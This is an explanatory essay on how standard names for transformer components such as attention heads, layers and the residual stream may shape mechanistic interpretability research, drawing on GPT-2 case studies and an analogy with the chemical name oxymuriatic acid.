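# How standardized naming of model components shapes what interpretability researchers look for

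## The parts of a transformer and their names

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares the work to recovering a computer program's source code from its compiled form. Researchers mostly study language models, which predict the next piece of a text, and nearly all of these use a design called the transformer. They describe their findings in terms of the transformer's parts: attention heads, layers, neurons, and positions in a running vector known as the residual stream. Each part has a standard name, so two laboratories that report on head 9 in layer 9 of the same model know that they mean the same few matrices.

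Anyone can look up a named part, switch it off, plot it and cite it. But a mechanism spread across parts of two attention heads and some neurons has no name until somebody coins one, so researchers may be slower to look for it or to recognise it when they find it. How often this happens is an open question. Researchers can't answer it from the names alone, because some names mark real boundaries in the mathematics and others reflect little more than an engineer's choice of sizes.

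### One token's way through GPT-2 small

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a model for translation. It had two halves, one to process the source sentence and one to produce the translation. Most language models since then, including GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, keep only the second half. GPT-2 small has around 120 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than current systems, so a researcher can study its internals on one ordinary computer, and many have.

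The sensible next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this pattern, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The model makes this prediction at the last word, "to", so that is the word to follow.

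A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The model then looks up "to" in a learned table, the embedding, which holds a vector of 768 numbers for every token. It adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's place in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each position has its own stream, and the model applies the same weights to all of them in parallel.

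Next comes the first attention layer, which contains twelve attention heads. Each head computes two things: where to look, and what to copy from there. For the first, it multiplies the stream at "to" by a matrix to get a short vector of 64 numbers, the query, and multiplies the stream at "to" and at every earlier position by another matrix to get a key for each. The dot product of the query with a key is a score for that position. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. For the second, a third matrix produces a value vector at each position, and the head takes the average of the values, weighted by the pattern. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the result for one head is

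$$r = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is 64 and the division keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. GPT-2 masks out later positions, so information moves only forward through the text. A final matrix, $W_O$, expands the 64 numbers back to 768, and the model adds them to the stream.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after attention. It multiplies the stream at "to" by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers and passes each one through a curved function. It then multiplies the results by a second matrix to get 768 numbers, which it adds to the stream. Each of the 3,072 values in the middle is called a neuron, and nothing else in a transformer has that name. The MLP handles one position at a time, so only attention can carry information from "Mary" to "to".

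The sum goes on to the next layer, which does the same with different weights. After twelve layers, a last matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at "to" into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. A small rescaling step, layer normalisation, comes before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the interpretability software library TransformerLens, tracks when the right name emerges in the stream at the last token. The stream contains no useful signal for that name before layer 7. The attention part of layer 9 supplies nearly all of the signal, and the next two attention layers slightly reduce it.

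### Counts and addresses

Twelve layers of twelve heads make 144 heads, and twelve MLPs of 3,072 neurons make 36,864 neurons. An address such as L9H9 identifies a head by its layer and its number within that layer. Layer and head numbers both start at zero, so L9H9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer, and the last head in the model is L11H11. The code in the TransformerLens notebook numbers the heads from 0 to 143 and divides by twelve to get the label, so head 117 gives 9, remainder 9. Wang and colleagues write the same head as 9.9. Many other places in the model, down to a single head's queries, also have names in TransformerLens, where they are called hook points.

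An address gives a part's location but not its function. Wang and colleagues found that L9H9 attends from the last token to the name that should come next and raises that name's logit, so they also gave it a functional name, calling it and two other heads "Name Mover Heads". A functional name implies a hypothesis, which may be wrong or hold only for the sentences tested. Both kinds of name spread easily. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints an answer in which the language model GPT-5 correctly lists L9H6 and L9H9 as primary name mover heads but credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and most of the co-authors were at Redwood Research.

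### Where the words came from

The terms "head" and "layer" came from the transformer's designers. Vaswani and colleagues wrote of "parallel attention layers, or heads", so "head" began as another name for a small attention layer that runs beside others. They split attention up because a single head averages over everything it attends to, whereas several heads with separate matrices can pick up different information from different positions at once. To keep the amount of arithmetic about the same as for one full-width head, they made each head narrow, with eight heads of 64 numbers each in a model 512 numbers wide. Neither the number of heads nor their width comes from a property of language. Afterwards, they looked at attention patterns for some example sentences and reported that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". That is thin evidence, but it shows that researchers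 have been asking what individual heads are for since the transformer was introduced.

"Layer" is more ambiguous. In the 2017 paper it can mean the whole block of attention plus MLP, the attention part alone, or, in the phrase just quoted, a single head. The TransformerLens notebook has a note about the "annoying terminology overload". Addresses use the first sense, so the 9 after the L is a block number.

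Researchers introduced the now-standard term "residual stream" later, to correct the expectations set up by an older name. Vaswani and colleagues had put a "residual connection" around each part of a layer, meaning that the part's output is added to its input instead of replacing it. Researchers usually went on calling the resulting vector the "embedding", as if it were still the entry from the lookup table. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) objected to that name. They preferred "residual stream" because it draws attention to the adding, and because they believed that much of the vector at a given position often holds information about other tokens, which the word "embedding" doesn't suggest.

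### Heads as separate, additive parts

Elhage and colleagues, a group at the AI company Anthropic, also changed how researchers think about heads. The original paper describes an attention layer as a single operation: lay the results of all the heads end to end and multiply the long vector by one large output matrix. Cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the same operation becomes a sum:

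$$\left[\,r_1,\; r_2,\;\dots,\; r_h\,\right]W_O \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{h} r_i\,W_O^{(i)}$$

The two sides are equal for any numbers. Engineers like the left side because graphics chips do one big multiplication faster than many small ones. Elhage and colleagues preferred the right side because it presents each head as an independent part with its own contribution. They say a head "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector to it.

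"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" divides the work of an attention head into two parts. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, which sets the attention pattern, and the value and output matrices matter only through theirs, which sets what the head copies. Once the pattern is fixed, the receiving position therefore does not affect what the head copies to it. Multiplying the first product by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, which the paper calls the QK circuit. Multiplying the second by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a similar table, called the OV circuit. Nanda uses the same two names for the products without the embedding and unembedding.

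The algebra shows that the outputs of the heads in a layer add up, but not that each head does a self-contained job. The equation would also hold if twelve heads shared one task, each supplying a twelfth. Nor are heads independent from one layer to the next, since the stream a later head takes in already contains what earlier heads added. Still, the division into heads isn't arbitrary. Each head has its own softmax, which is non-linear, so blending two heads with different attention patterns into two new ones would change the layer's behaviour. The number after the H is arbitrary, because reordering the heads and their blocks of $W_O$ leaves the sum unchanged.

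The stream has no such internal boundaries. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating its 768 axes, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 412 to mean anything by itself. Researchers describe this by saying that the stream lacks a privileged basis. Nanda adds that the usual training algorithm and the rounding of numbers in the computer do favour the original axes a little.

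The framework also includes a unit that has no address of its own. When one head copies information to a position and a later head copies it on from there, the pair behaves like a single head whose attention pattern and OV matrix are the products of the two heads' patterns and matrices. Elhage and colleagues named these pairs virtual attention heads. Removing the effect of all such pairs made little difference in the small model they examined, but they suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger models. GPT-2 small has 144 ordinary heads and 9,504 possible pairs from different layers. Elhage and colleagues later corrected their diagram of which heads feed into which, because a software bug had distorted it. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads.

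Elhage and colleagues reached these results mostly by studying toy transformers of one or two layers, without biases, layer normalisation or MLPs. They argued, reasonably, that nearly all of the biases and normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. Leaving out the MLPs was more serious. In a standard layer of width $d$, the attention matrices hold about $4d^2$ parameters and the MLP about $8d^2$, so the toy models lacked about two-thirds of the parameters in an ordinary layer. Elhage and colleagues called this "a major weakness" and explained that they had made early progress on heads and very little on MLPs. Here, at least, the focus on heads came from ease of analysis rather than from naming, since MLP neurons had perfectly good names too.

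### What researchers do with the parts

Ablation means removing or replacing the activity of some unit and measuring what changes in the output. The crude version sets the activity to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts depend on a typical non-zero value. They instead used the unit's average activity over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about which name the unit carries but preserves the information that it carries a name. In a side experiment, the model could still supply the right name when they ablated any single MLP after the first, but not when they ablated all the MLPs after the first. A researcher who tests named parts one at a time could therefore miss a job that several of them share.

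Activation patching works by transplant. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and sees how far the output shifts. In the TransformerLens notebook the clean input is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted one has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which flips the right answer. The measure is the logit difference, the score of the clean answer minus the score of the other name. It averages 3.55 on the clean inputs and −3.55 on the corrupted ones, and the effect of a patch is

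$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. If the researcher patches the residual stream at the second name, the score comes out near 1 in the early layers. From layers 7 and 8 on, the place to patch is the final "to", because attention has moved the information there.

A circuit is a set of connected units that, according to its proposers, carries out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, in seven classes, for the name task. The definition doesn't specify what the units are, and researchers have chosen different ones. Wang and colleagues treated the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and neurons, and noted that earlier work on image models had used features, which are finer-grained, as the nodes.

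A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is Python code". Nanda admits that the idea is fuzzy. Most researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remarked in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be very convenient if each neuron stood for one feature, with one neuron for the colour red, say, and another for a left-facing curve.

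Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things. The blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice. Heads can be polysemantic too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year (1 and 776) to each other, does the same for the fragments of a long word, and links a line break to the one before it. Earlier work had studied only the line-break behavior.

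Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. A model is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. GPT-2 small has to distinguish some 50,000 tokens in a stream 768 numbers wide, so it can hardly give each token a direction at right angles to all the others. Overlapping directions interfere, but the interference seldom matters if most features are absent most of the time. Superposition among neurons guarantees that some of them are polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, if two neurons encode two features along the diagonals between them, both neurons respond to both features. There are still only as many features as dimensions, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the features.

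If features don't line up with neurons, researchers need some other way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that they train for this purpose on activations collected from the model. It takes in a vector $x$, perhaps the 768 numbers of the residual stream at one position, and expands it into a much longer list $f$ of, say, 24,000 numbers, none of them negative. Then it tries to rebuild the original from that list. Training minimises

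$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The first term punishes errors and the second punishes activity, so the network learns to describe each vector with a few dozen active entries and leave the rest at zero. (The average number of active entries is the L0 of the autoencoder.) Every entry has a fixed direction that it contributes to the reconstruction. Researchers read the texts on which an entry is most active, give it a label, and treat it as a candidate feature. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the length of the list and the weight $\lambda$ are the researcher's to choose.

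A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, including the long list of mostly inactive entries, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. While an autoencoder describes what a vector contains at one place in the model, a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, so a researcher can substitute it for the MLP and trace which entries in one layer feed which entries in a later one. That is hard to do with the original MLP because nearly every feature passes through many neurons and nearly every neuron handles many features. The analysis omits whatever the transcoder fails to predict, unless the researcher adds it back as an unexplained error term.

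## How a naming standard could bias research

An address such as L9H9 can be wrong only if somebody has miscounted, but a functional name such as "name mover head" can be wrong about what the head does. The unit of analysis, which is separate from both, is the kind of thing a study measures and intervenes on, here attention heads in general. A researcher chooses it, so it can suit a purpose well or badly but can't be true or false. The point of access is the place where software lets the researcher read or overwrite the head's output. To claim that name movers exist is to claim that the model has parts whose job is to move names, and that it would have them even if nobody had ever drawn a diagram of a transformer.

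All five are easy to confuse for a well-studied head because they involve the same few matrices, but they don't always coincide. A single coordinate of the residual stream has an address and a point of access but is unlikely to make a useful unit. A virtual attention head is a unit without an address. The label "name mover" covers three heads. A researcher can also use heads as the unit for a whole study while doubting that they are the model's real working parts.

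Claims about what exists need the most support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two standards for explanations. An explanation is ontologically faithful if it describes what is really there, and instrumentally adequate if it serves its purpose, such as prediction or control. Their example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A simple classifier trained on BERT's activations can identify parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy, and people often conclude that BERT represents them. But similar classifiers also do well on randomly assigned labels. And when another group erased the part-of-speech information from BERT's activations, the model predicted words almost as well as before. So BERT may not be using this information, even though a classifier can extract it.

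If a researcher patches attention head L9H9 and the answer changes, the researcher can use that head to change the behaviour, at least for the sentences tested. Other pathways through the model might produce the behaviour equally well, so Joshi and colleagues object when researchers call the patched part "the" mechanism.

### The argument in five premises

The case that standard names bias research goes roughly like this:

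1. A standard name makes a part cheap to study.
2. Researchers favour units that are cheap to study.
3. They then state their results, and build their benchmarks, in those units.
4. Some important mechanisms don't line up with the units.
5. So researchers miss those mechanisms or misdescribe them.

Names matter only in the first step of this argument. If attention heads are easy to study for some other reason, the later steps still follow, and better names wouldn't reduce the bias.

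### What a name saves

A component's address, such as "head 9 in layer 9", is useful only to people who have the same model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), traces the use of shared models back to about 2012. Before then, researchers typically built a new network for each study. Once laboratories share a model, a second group can repeat a test on the same head or build on what others have found about it.

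*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a standard record can help researchers look up existing measurements. The experiment kept the analyses the same and changed only the format of the results. Each component got an entry with six fields, including its identity, the concepts associated with it and its relations to other components. On two networks, neither of them a transformer, 89.6% and 96.8% of the top five search results were relevant, compared with 18.0% and 20.4% for a text search over the same statistics. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of names, because the new format differed from the old in several ways at once. It also didn't test how easily researchers find a mechanism for the first time.

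A sceptic could also argue the reverse, that heads may have standard names because they were already easy to study. The transformer's designers had divided attention into a small number of separate pieces, and numbering them took no effort. Counting the pieces is one way to see how much of the ease comes from the division itself.

### Counting the candidates

To find out which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matter for the name task, a researcher can ablate each head in turn and rank them by the damage. That takes 144 runs for each test sentence. Testing every pair takes 10,296 runs and every group of three takes 487,344, which is tedious but possible. But a mechanism could occupy any subset of the heads, and the number of subsets is

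$$2^{144} \approx 2.2\times 10^{43}$$

Testing every subset of the 144 heads would take about $7\times10^{29}$ years at a million tests a second. Knowing the size of the circuit in advance doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, and there are about $3\times10^{28}$ ways to pick 26 heads out of 144, which would take nearly a quadrillion years to test at the same speed.

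A researcher can't list every direction in activation space. A direction in the residual stream is a point on a sphere in 768 dimensions, and the points on a sphere are uncountable, so even an infinite list would leave some out. Computers round their numbers, which makes the number of directions finite but still far too large to list. If every coordinate could only be plus or minus one fixed value, there would still be $2^{768}$ directions, or about $10^{231}$.

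Mueller and colleagues organise their whole survey around this kind of trade-off. They sort studies by unit of analysis, which they call a mediator because it stands between input and output in a chain of causes. The usual score for a mediator $V$ is its indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V=v \mid x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V=v') \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $m$ is some measure of the output such as the logit difference, $v$ is the value that $V$ would naturally take, and "do" means that the researcher has set it to $v'$ instead. Ablation and activation patching both fit this formula, with different choices of $v'$. Nothing in it restricts $V$ to a part with a name. It could be a neuron, a direction, or eleven heads and half an MLP. The restriction comes from how many candidates a researcher can afford to try. The survey's assessment of the main options, with counts added for GPT-2 small,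 is as follows:

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Attraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, or its attention or MLP part | 12 layers, 24 parts | So few that even slow methods are affordable | Too coarse to explain much; replacing a layer's whole output amounts to replacing the input |
| Attention head | 144 | Few, and they carry information between tokens | Almost always polysemantic; other heads may compensate for a missing one |
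| MLP neuron | 36,864 | Fine-grained, and researchers can test each one | Often responds to several unrelated things |
| Set of heads | $2^{144}$ | Can capture work that several heads share | Far too many to test, and often still polysemantic |
| Direction | Uncountable | Easier to interpret, and allows more precise control | Researchers usually have to train something extra to find it, and it may not reflect what the model does |

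Heads and neurons are also attractive to study because they are already in the model. A researcher who studies them doesn't have to train an extra network and then worry about whether the result describes the language model or the extra network.

It would be a mistake to take the counts too literally, because nobody has to search exhaustively. Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by a guided manual search. Other researchers build up a set greedily, adding at each step whichever head helps most. Another shortcut uses gradients. The effect of changing neuron $i$ from $h_i$ to $h_i'$ is approximately

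$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}\,(h_i'-h_i)$$

and one forward and one backward pass through the model give the slopes for all the neurons together. Even the infinity of directions is less of an obstacle than it seems. Nearby directions do nearly the same thing, so an optimiser can start anywhere and move by small steps towards a better one.

These shortcuts have their own drawbacks. An optimiser needs data and a target, and different random starts can lead to different answers. The gradient formula is a straight-line approximation to a curved function. Greedy searches can miss components that back each other up. If two heads can each do a job alone, ablating either one changes nothing, so a search that begins with single heads may discard both. This happens with real heads, and researchers call it the hydra effect.

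The counting argument explains a lot about why researchers study heads, but it doesn't depend on what the heads are called. Without any labels in software libraries, GPT-2 small would still have 144 heads, and a few lines of code could still loop through them.

### Do researchers really take the cheap option?

A naming standard could bias research to some extent. Sets of neurons can represent strictly more than single neurons can, yet few people study them. Mueller and colleagues attribute this partly to the explosion in the number of possible sets and partly to the fact that sets can be polysemantic too. They also suggest, as an informed judgement rather than a measured result, that libraries such as TransformerLens encourage a focus on heads, neurons and layers by making interventions there especially easy.

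But the compute required can't be the whole explanation for which units researchers choose. The survey advises choosing a unit to suit the goal. Directions are a good starting point for explaining a behaviour, while heads or layers may be enough for finding where to edit the model. Researchers have also been willing to spend more compute on units they think are better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders as the most popular way to decompose a model without labelled data. These methods typically involve training an extra network for each layer, with more parameters than the layer has. Their popularity is hard to explain if researchers simply prefer whatever takes the least compute. The compute required probably has more influence on where researchers look first.

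### Records and benchmarks

Once people have chosen a unit, they may get stuck with it. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Bowker and Star studied classification systems such as the International Classification of Diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They treat classifications as infrastructure, like roads or plumbing. Many people build on them, but they are "ordinarily invisible" while they work. Bowker and Star argue that anyone who sets up a category favours one point of view and leaves another out, which they consider unavoidable and not bad in itself, but dangerous.

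Interpretability research shows small signs of this. In an earlier version of their survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) said in a footnote that they would use "component" mainly for neurons and attention heads. They called this usage imprecise but adopted it because those were the pieces people studied. The six-field record described above has one field for attention heads and another for relations between components. A researcher could use the relations field to record a mechanism that spans several heads, but only as a set of links between parts that already have their own entries.

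Evaluation has a similar problem. Mueller and colleagues found that in most studies, researchers devise their own tests and compare their results only with those of methods that use the same mediators. If methods that use attention heads are compared only with each other, researchers can't learn whether heads were a good choice of mediator.

Still, researchers don't have to do it this way. Faithfulness, for instance, measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and the calculation is the same whether the circuit consists of heads or learned features. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and others released in 2025, has one track for circuits made of a model's built-in parts and another that compares different kinds of unit. So the lock-in exists but is weak, and some researchers are already working to undo it.

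### A word that marks a community

The clearest case of vocabulary affecting this field is the field's own name. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four senses of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The narrow technical sense is finding the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output. The broad technical sense covers any research on a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers all work from a particular community, which grew up around the AI safety movement and a series of articles by researchers at OpenAI and later Anthropic. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

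Chris Olah coined the term while working on image models. The dominant approach there was to highlight the pixels that most influenced a decision, and Olah wanted a word for something different, namely working out what the neurons and weights compute. In computer vision the contrast made sense. But when the community moved on to language models in 2021, it arrived in a field where other researchers had been examining neurons, attention patterns and internal representations for about five years. From then on "mechanistic" told readers more about who had written a paper than about what was in it. In a popular guide from 2022, Nanda classified activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper to which the guide credited the technique, even though that paper's authors had used it. (Two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.)

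Saphra and Wiegreffe think the split has harmed research. Popular tutorials tend to begin their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers miss earlier work and sometimes repeat it. It is harder to say how much the label contributed to this. The two communities also had different forums, motives and funding, and would probably have read too little of each other's work under any name. But the label made the boundary easier to see and perhaps easier to maintain.

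The history is also some evidence against the theory that standard names for model parts drew people to those parts. Researchers in the older community were assigning functions to individual neurons by 2017 and to attention heads by 2019, well before TransformerLens. Two groups that read little of each other's work studied much the same units, most likely because both were looking at the same architecture with the same limited computing power.

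### Mechanisms that don't line up with the parts

Scientists were looking for the parts responsible for particular functions long before machine learning. In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson examined how life scientists arrive at mechanistic explanations, using cases from cell biology, genetics and the study of the brain. They identify two rules of thumb, decomposition, which separates a system into functional and structural components, and localization, which assigns specific functions to specific structures. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel argues that using these rules is what makes a model mechanistic. Both rules have a good record, but both can fail. A researcher applies both at once when they find that ablating L9H9 hurts the name task and conclude that L9H9 performs it.

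There is good reason to think they often fail for the built-in parts of a transformer. Sharkey and colleagues say that networks don't naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, citing polysemantic neurons and heads, and research suggesting that some representations are spread over several heads or layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a more recent survey, also lists distributed computation among the reasons analysing large models takes so much time and money, and warns that the hydra effect can undermine attempts to locate a behaviour in one component.

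*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a quite different kind of candidate unit. In "Mary thanked John", the role is the person doing the thanking, and Mary is its filler. In many of the cases studied, networks represented such a pairing by multiplying a vector for the filler with a vector for the role, and the products causally influenced behaviour. No head or neuron is designed to correspond to such a product. The paper warns that researchers' analyses "will be doomed" if they start from wrong assumptions about a network's basic units.

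That seems too strong, because a head can do different things depending on what other components are doing and still be a proper part. *Getting over Atomism*, a philosophy of science paper with a case study from neuroscience, argues that complexity rules out atomism, the idea that each part has its own function whatever the other parts are doing. Complexity still allows a decomposition that defines parts by what they do in interaction with the rest. On this view, researchers who discover that L9H9 depends on earlier heads need to describe L9H9 more fully, but they can keep it as a unit.

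Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains good explanations in which localization and decomposition both fail. If some of what language models do is like that, defining attention heads more carefully won't make it explainable in terms of heads. Existing evidence shows that many mechanisms are spread across components, but not how many of them a contextual description in terms of heads would fail to capture.

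### Missed, or described in another way

A naming standard could lead researchers to miss some mechanisms and misdescribe others. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to expect both. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists learn their vocabulary together with a stock of solved problems, and that they use those words to sort the world into kinds before any particular experiment begins. Astronomers before Copernicus counted the sun and the moon as planets, but not the earth. Copernicus's followers had to change what "planet" meant in order to state his theory properly. Interpretability researchers might similarly find it awkward to report a mechanism that isn't on the standard list of parts.

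But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because an address doesn't contain a theory the way the chemical name "oxymuriatic acid" did. The vocabulary of interpretability is also much less settled than that of astronomy before Copernicus. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", Kuhn's idea of a science whose members haven't yet agreed on the basics. Researchers who constantly argue about the right unit are unlikely to let any one answer limit what they look for.

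Williams and colleagues also question the idea of misdescription, because calling a description wrong for using the wrong units assumes that a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the one true level. A decomposition of a model should likewise count as good if it helps people understand, predict and change the model for the purpose at hand. This is a fair reply to the claim that heads are the wrong units. It is a weaker reply to the complaint that researchers miss things, because anyone who accepts that several decompositions can be good has good reason to worry about a field that tries only one.

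A transformer trained on games of Othello provides a fairly clear example of a misdescription that was later corrected. Li and colleagues supposed that the model tracked which squares held black pieces and which held white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that it tracks "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so its representation flips with every turn. Mueller and colleagues cite this case to argue for methods that don't require researchers to guess the concepts beforehand. The misleading terms came from the game rather than from names for heads or layers, and the correction took about a year.

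Stories like this are weak evidence that the field corrects itself, because they include only the missed mechanisms that somebody later found. If the vocabulary does serious damage, it would be in the mechanisms that nobody has found yet, which can't be counted.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the strength of the evidence for them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Typical examples were calling a patching result "the" circuit and describing a classifier's success with a verb like "encodes". Joshi and colleagues note that such verbs may be no more than professional convention, and the study was only a pilot. It is good evidence of loose language about causes, but it doesn't show that the choice of unit is responsible, since people can overstate a result about a learned feature just as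 easily as one about an attention head.

### Separating names from other causes

At least four things could explain why researchers study heads so much: the names, the architecture, the amount of computation required, and habit. These nearly always occur together, but there are exceptions. The MLP neurons that Elhage and colleagues left out of their toy models had addresses, and so do the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which few researchers treat as units. A name therefore isn't enough to make researchers study a component.

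A name could still affect which of several otherwise similar units researchers study. One test would compare heads that are equally important and equally easy to ablate, some with a functional name in the literature and some without, to see which attract later studies. The result would be hard to interpret, because researchers tend to name components that have already turned out to be interesting. Another test could look at what happens when somebody publishes a ready-made sparse autoencoder for a popular model, which makes its features much easier to study. A jump in such studies would show that effort or access matters. But the release usually numbers the features as well, so the jump wouldn't separate the effect of names from the effect of access.

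The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigns participants to different naming schemes. Researchers could train a small model to contain a known mechanism spread over two heads, then ask many people to explain the model's behaviour. Half would use an interface that lists heads by address. The other half would have the same activations, tools and compute, but their interface would name pairs of heads, or directions, instead. If the second group found the mechanism more often, neither the architecture nor the amount of compute could explain the difference, and random assignment would control for habit.

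AI systems that do research could make such an experiment practical, since the same system can attempt the same problem hundreds of times. *Mechanist* (2026) describes one that uses a library of 32 methods, in eleven families, to investigate the mechanisms of neural networks. Running it under two naming schemes would be fairly simple, but the results might not carry over to people. A language model trained on thousands of papers about attention heads has already picked up the field's habits, and several of the methods in the library begin by ranking or replacing components. A system like this might look for heads whatever the interface called them.

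## How the name oxymuriatic acid carried a mistaken theory

Something similar to this experiment happened in chemistry, but without a control group. In 1787 four French chemists replaced much of the field's vocabulary with names that describe what each substance is made of. They classed the gas now called chlorine as an "oxygenated" acid, a name soon shortened to oxymuriatic acid. The gas contains no oxygen, but nearly all chemists believed that it did until 1810. A functional name such as "name mover head" is also a hypothesis about the thing it names, so how much the name oxymuriatic acid contributed to the delay matters for interpretability.

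### The theory behind the name

The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele made the gas in 1774, as Chang recounts in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, by mixing a manganese mineral with muriatic acid, the old term for hydrochloric acid. In modern notation the reaction is

$$\mathrm{MnO_2 + 4\,HCl \rightarrow MnCl_2 + 2\,H_2O + Cl_2}$$

Chemists at the time believed that things gave off a substance called phlogiston when they burned. Scheele thought the mineral had taken phlogiston out of the acid, so he named the gas "dephlogisticated muriatic acid".

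Antoine Lavoisier replaced the phlogiston theory of burning with one in which a burning substance combines with oxygen from the air. Burnt sulphur and burnt phosphorus both form acids with water, and Lavoisier inferred that oxygen makes all acids acidic. He coined the word "oxygen" from the Greek for "acid-former". According to *Air and Water*, a chapter in a biography of Henry Cavendish, the English chemist objected in 1784 that the rule didn't fit muriatic acid. Lavoisier knew that nobody had extracted oxygen from certain acids, but Chang reports that he was confident better techniques would succeed.

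Lavoisier, Guyton de Morveau, Claude-Louis Berthollet and Antoine François de Fourcroy took this theory for granted in their 1787 system of names. They treated every acid as oxygen plus one other substance, and named the acid after the other substance. Endings showed the proportion of oxygen. Sulphuric acid has more oxygen than sulphurous acid, and the two form sulphates and sulphites respectively. In the 1789 *Preface to Elements of Chemistry*, Lavoisier claimed that a chemist could tell from a compound's name alone which combustible substance it contained, and whether and in what proportion that substance was combined with oxygen. He wrote that "the word ought to produce the idea", and that the idea should be a picture of the fact. The four kept familiar names where they could, but replaced those they thought "express evidently false ideas". They objected to "butter of antimony", for instance,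 because the substance is poisonous.

Muriatic acid kept its old name, which comes from the Latin for brine. Berthollet had studied Scheele's gas in 1785 and concluded that it was muriatic acid with extra oxygen. This was a sensible reading of the evidence. The gas came from a mineral that does contain oxygen, and when Berthollet left a solution of it in the light, oxygen bubbled off and muriatic acid remained. (The oxygen came from the water, but nobody had shown that yet.) The accepted view then looked like this:

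| Substance | Accepted composition before 1810 | Modern composition |
|---|---|---|
| Muriatic acid | Muriatic radical and oxygen | Hydrogen and chlorine |
| Oxymuriatic acid | Muriatic radical and more oxygen | Chlorine alone |
| Muriate of soda (table salt) | Muriatic acid and soda | Sodium and chlorine |
| Muriatic radical | An element nobody had isolated | Does not exist |

The muriatic radical was whatever would be left of muriatic acid if the oxygen were removed. Lavoisier listed it in his table of simple substances, directly below sulphur, phosphorus and charcoal, with the remark "Still unknown". This broke the rule he had set out in the preface, where he defined an element as the last point that chemical analysis can reach and told chemists never to suppose a substance compound until experiment proved it so. By that standard, he should have listed oxymuriatic acid instead of the radical.

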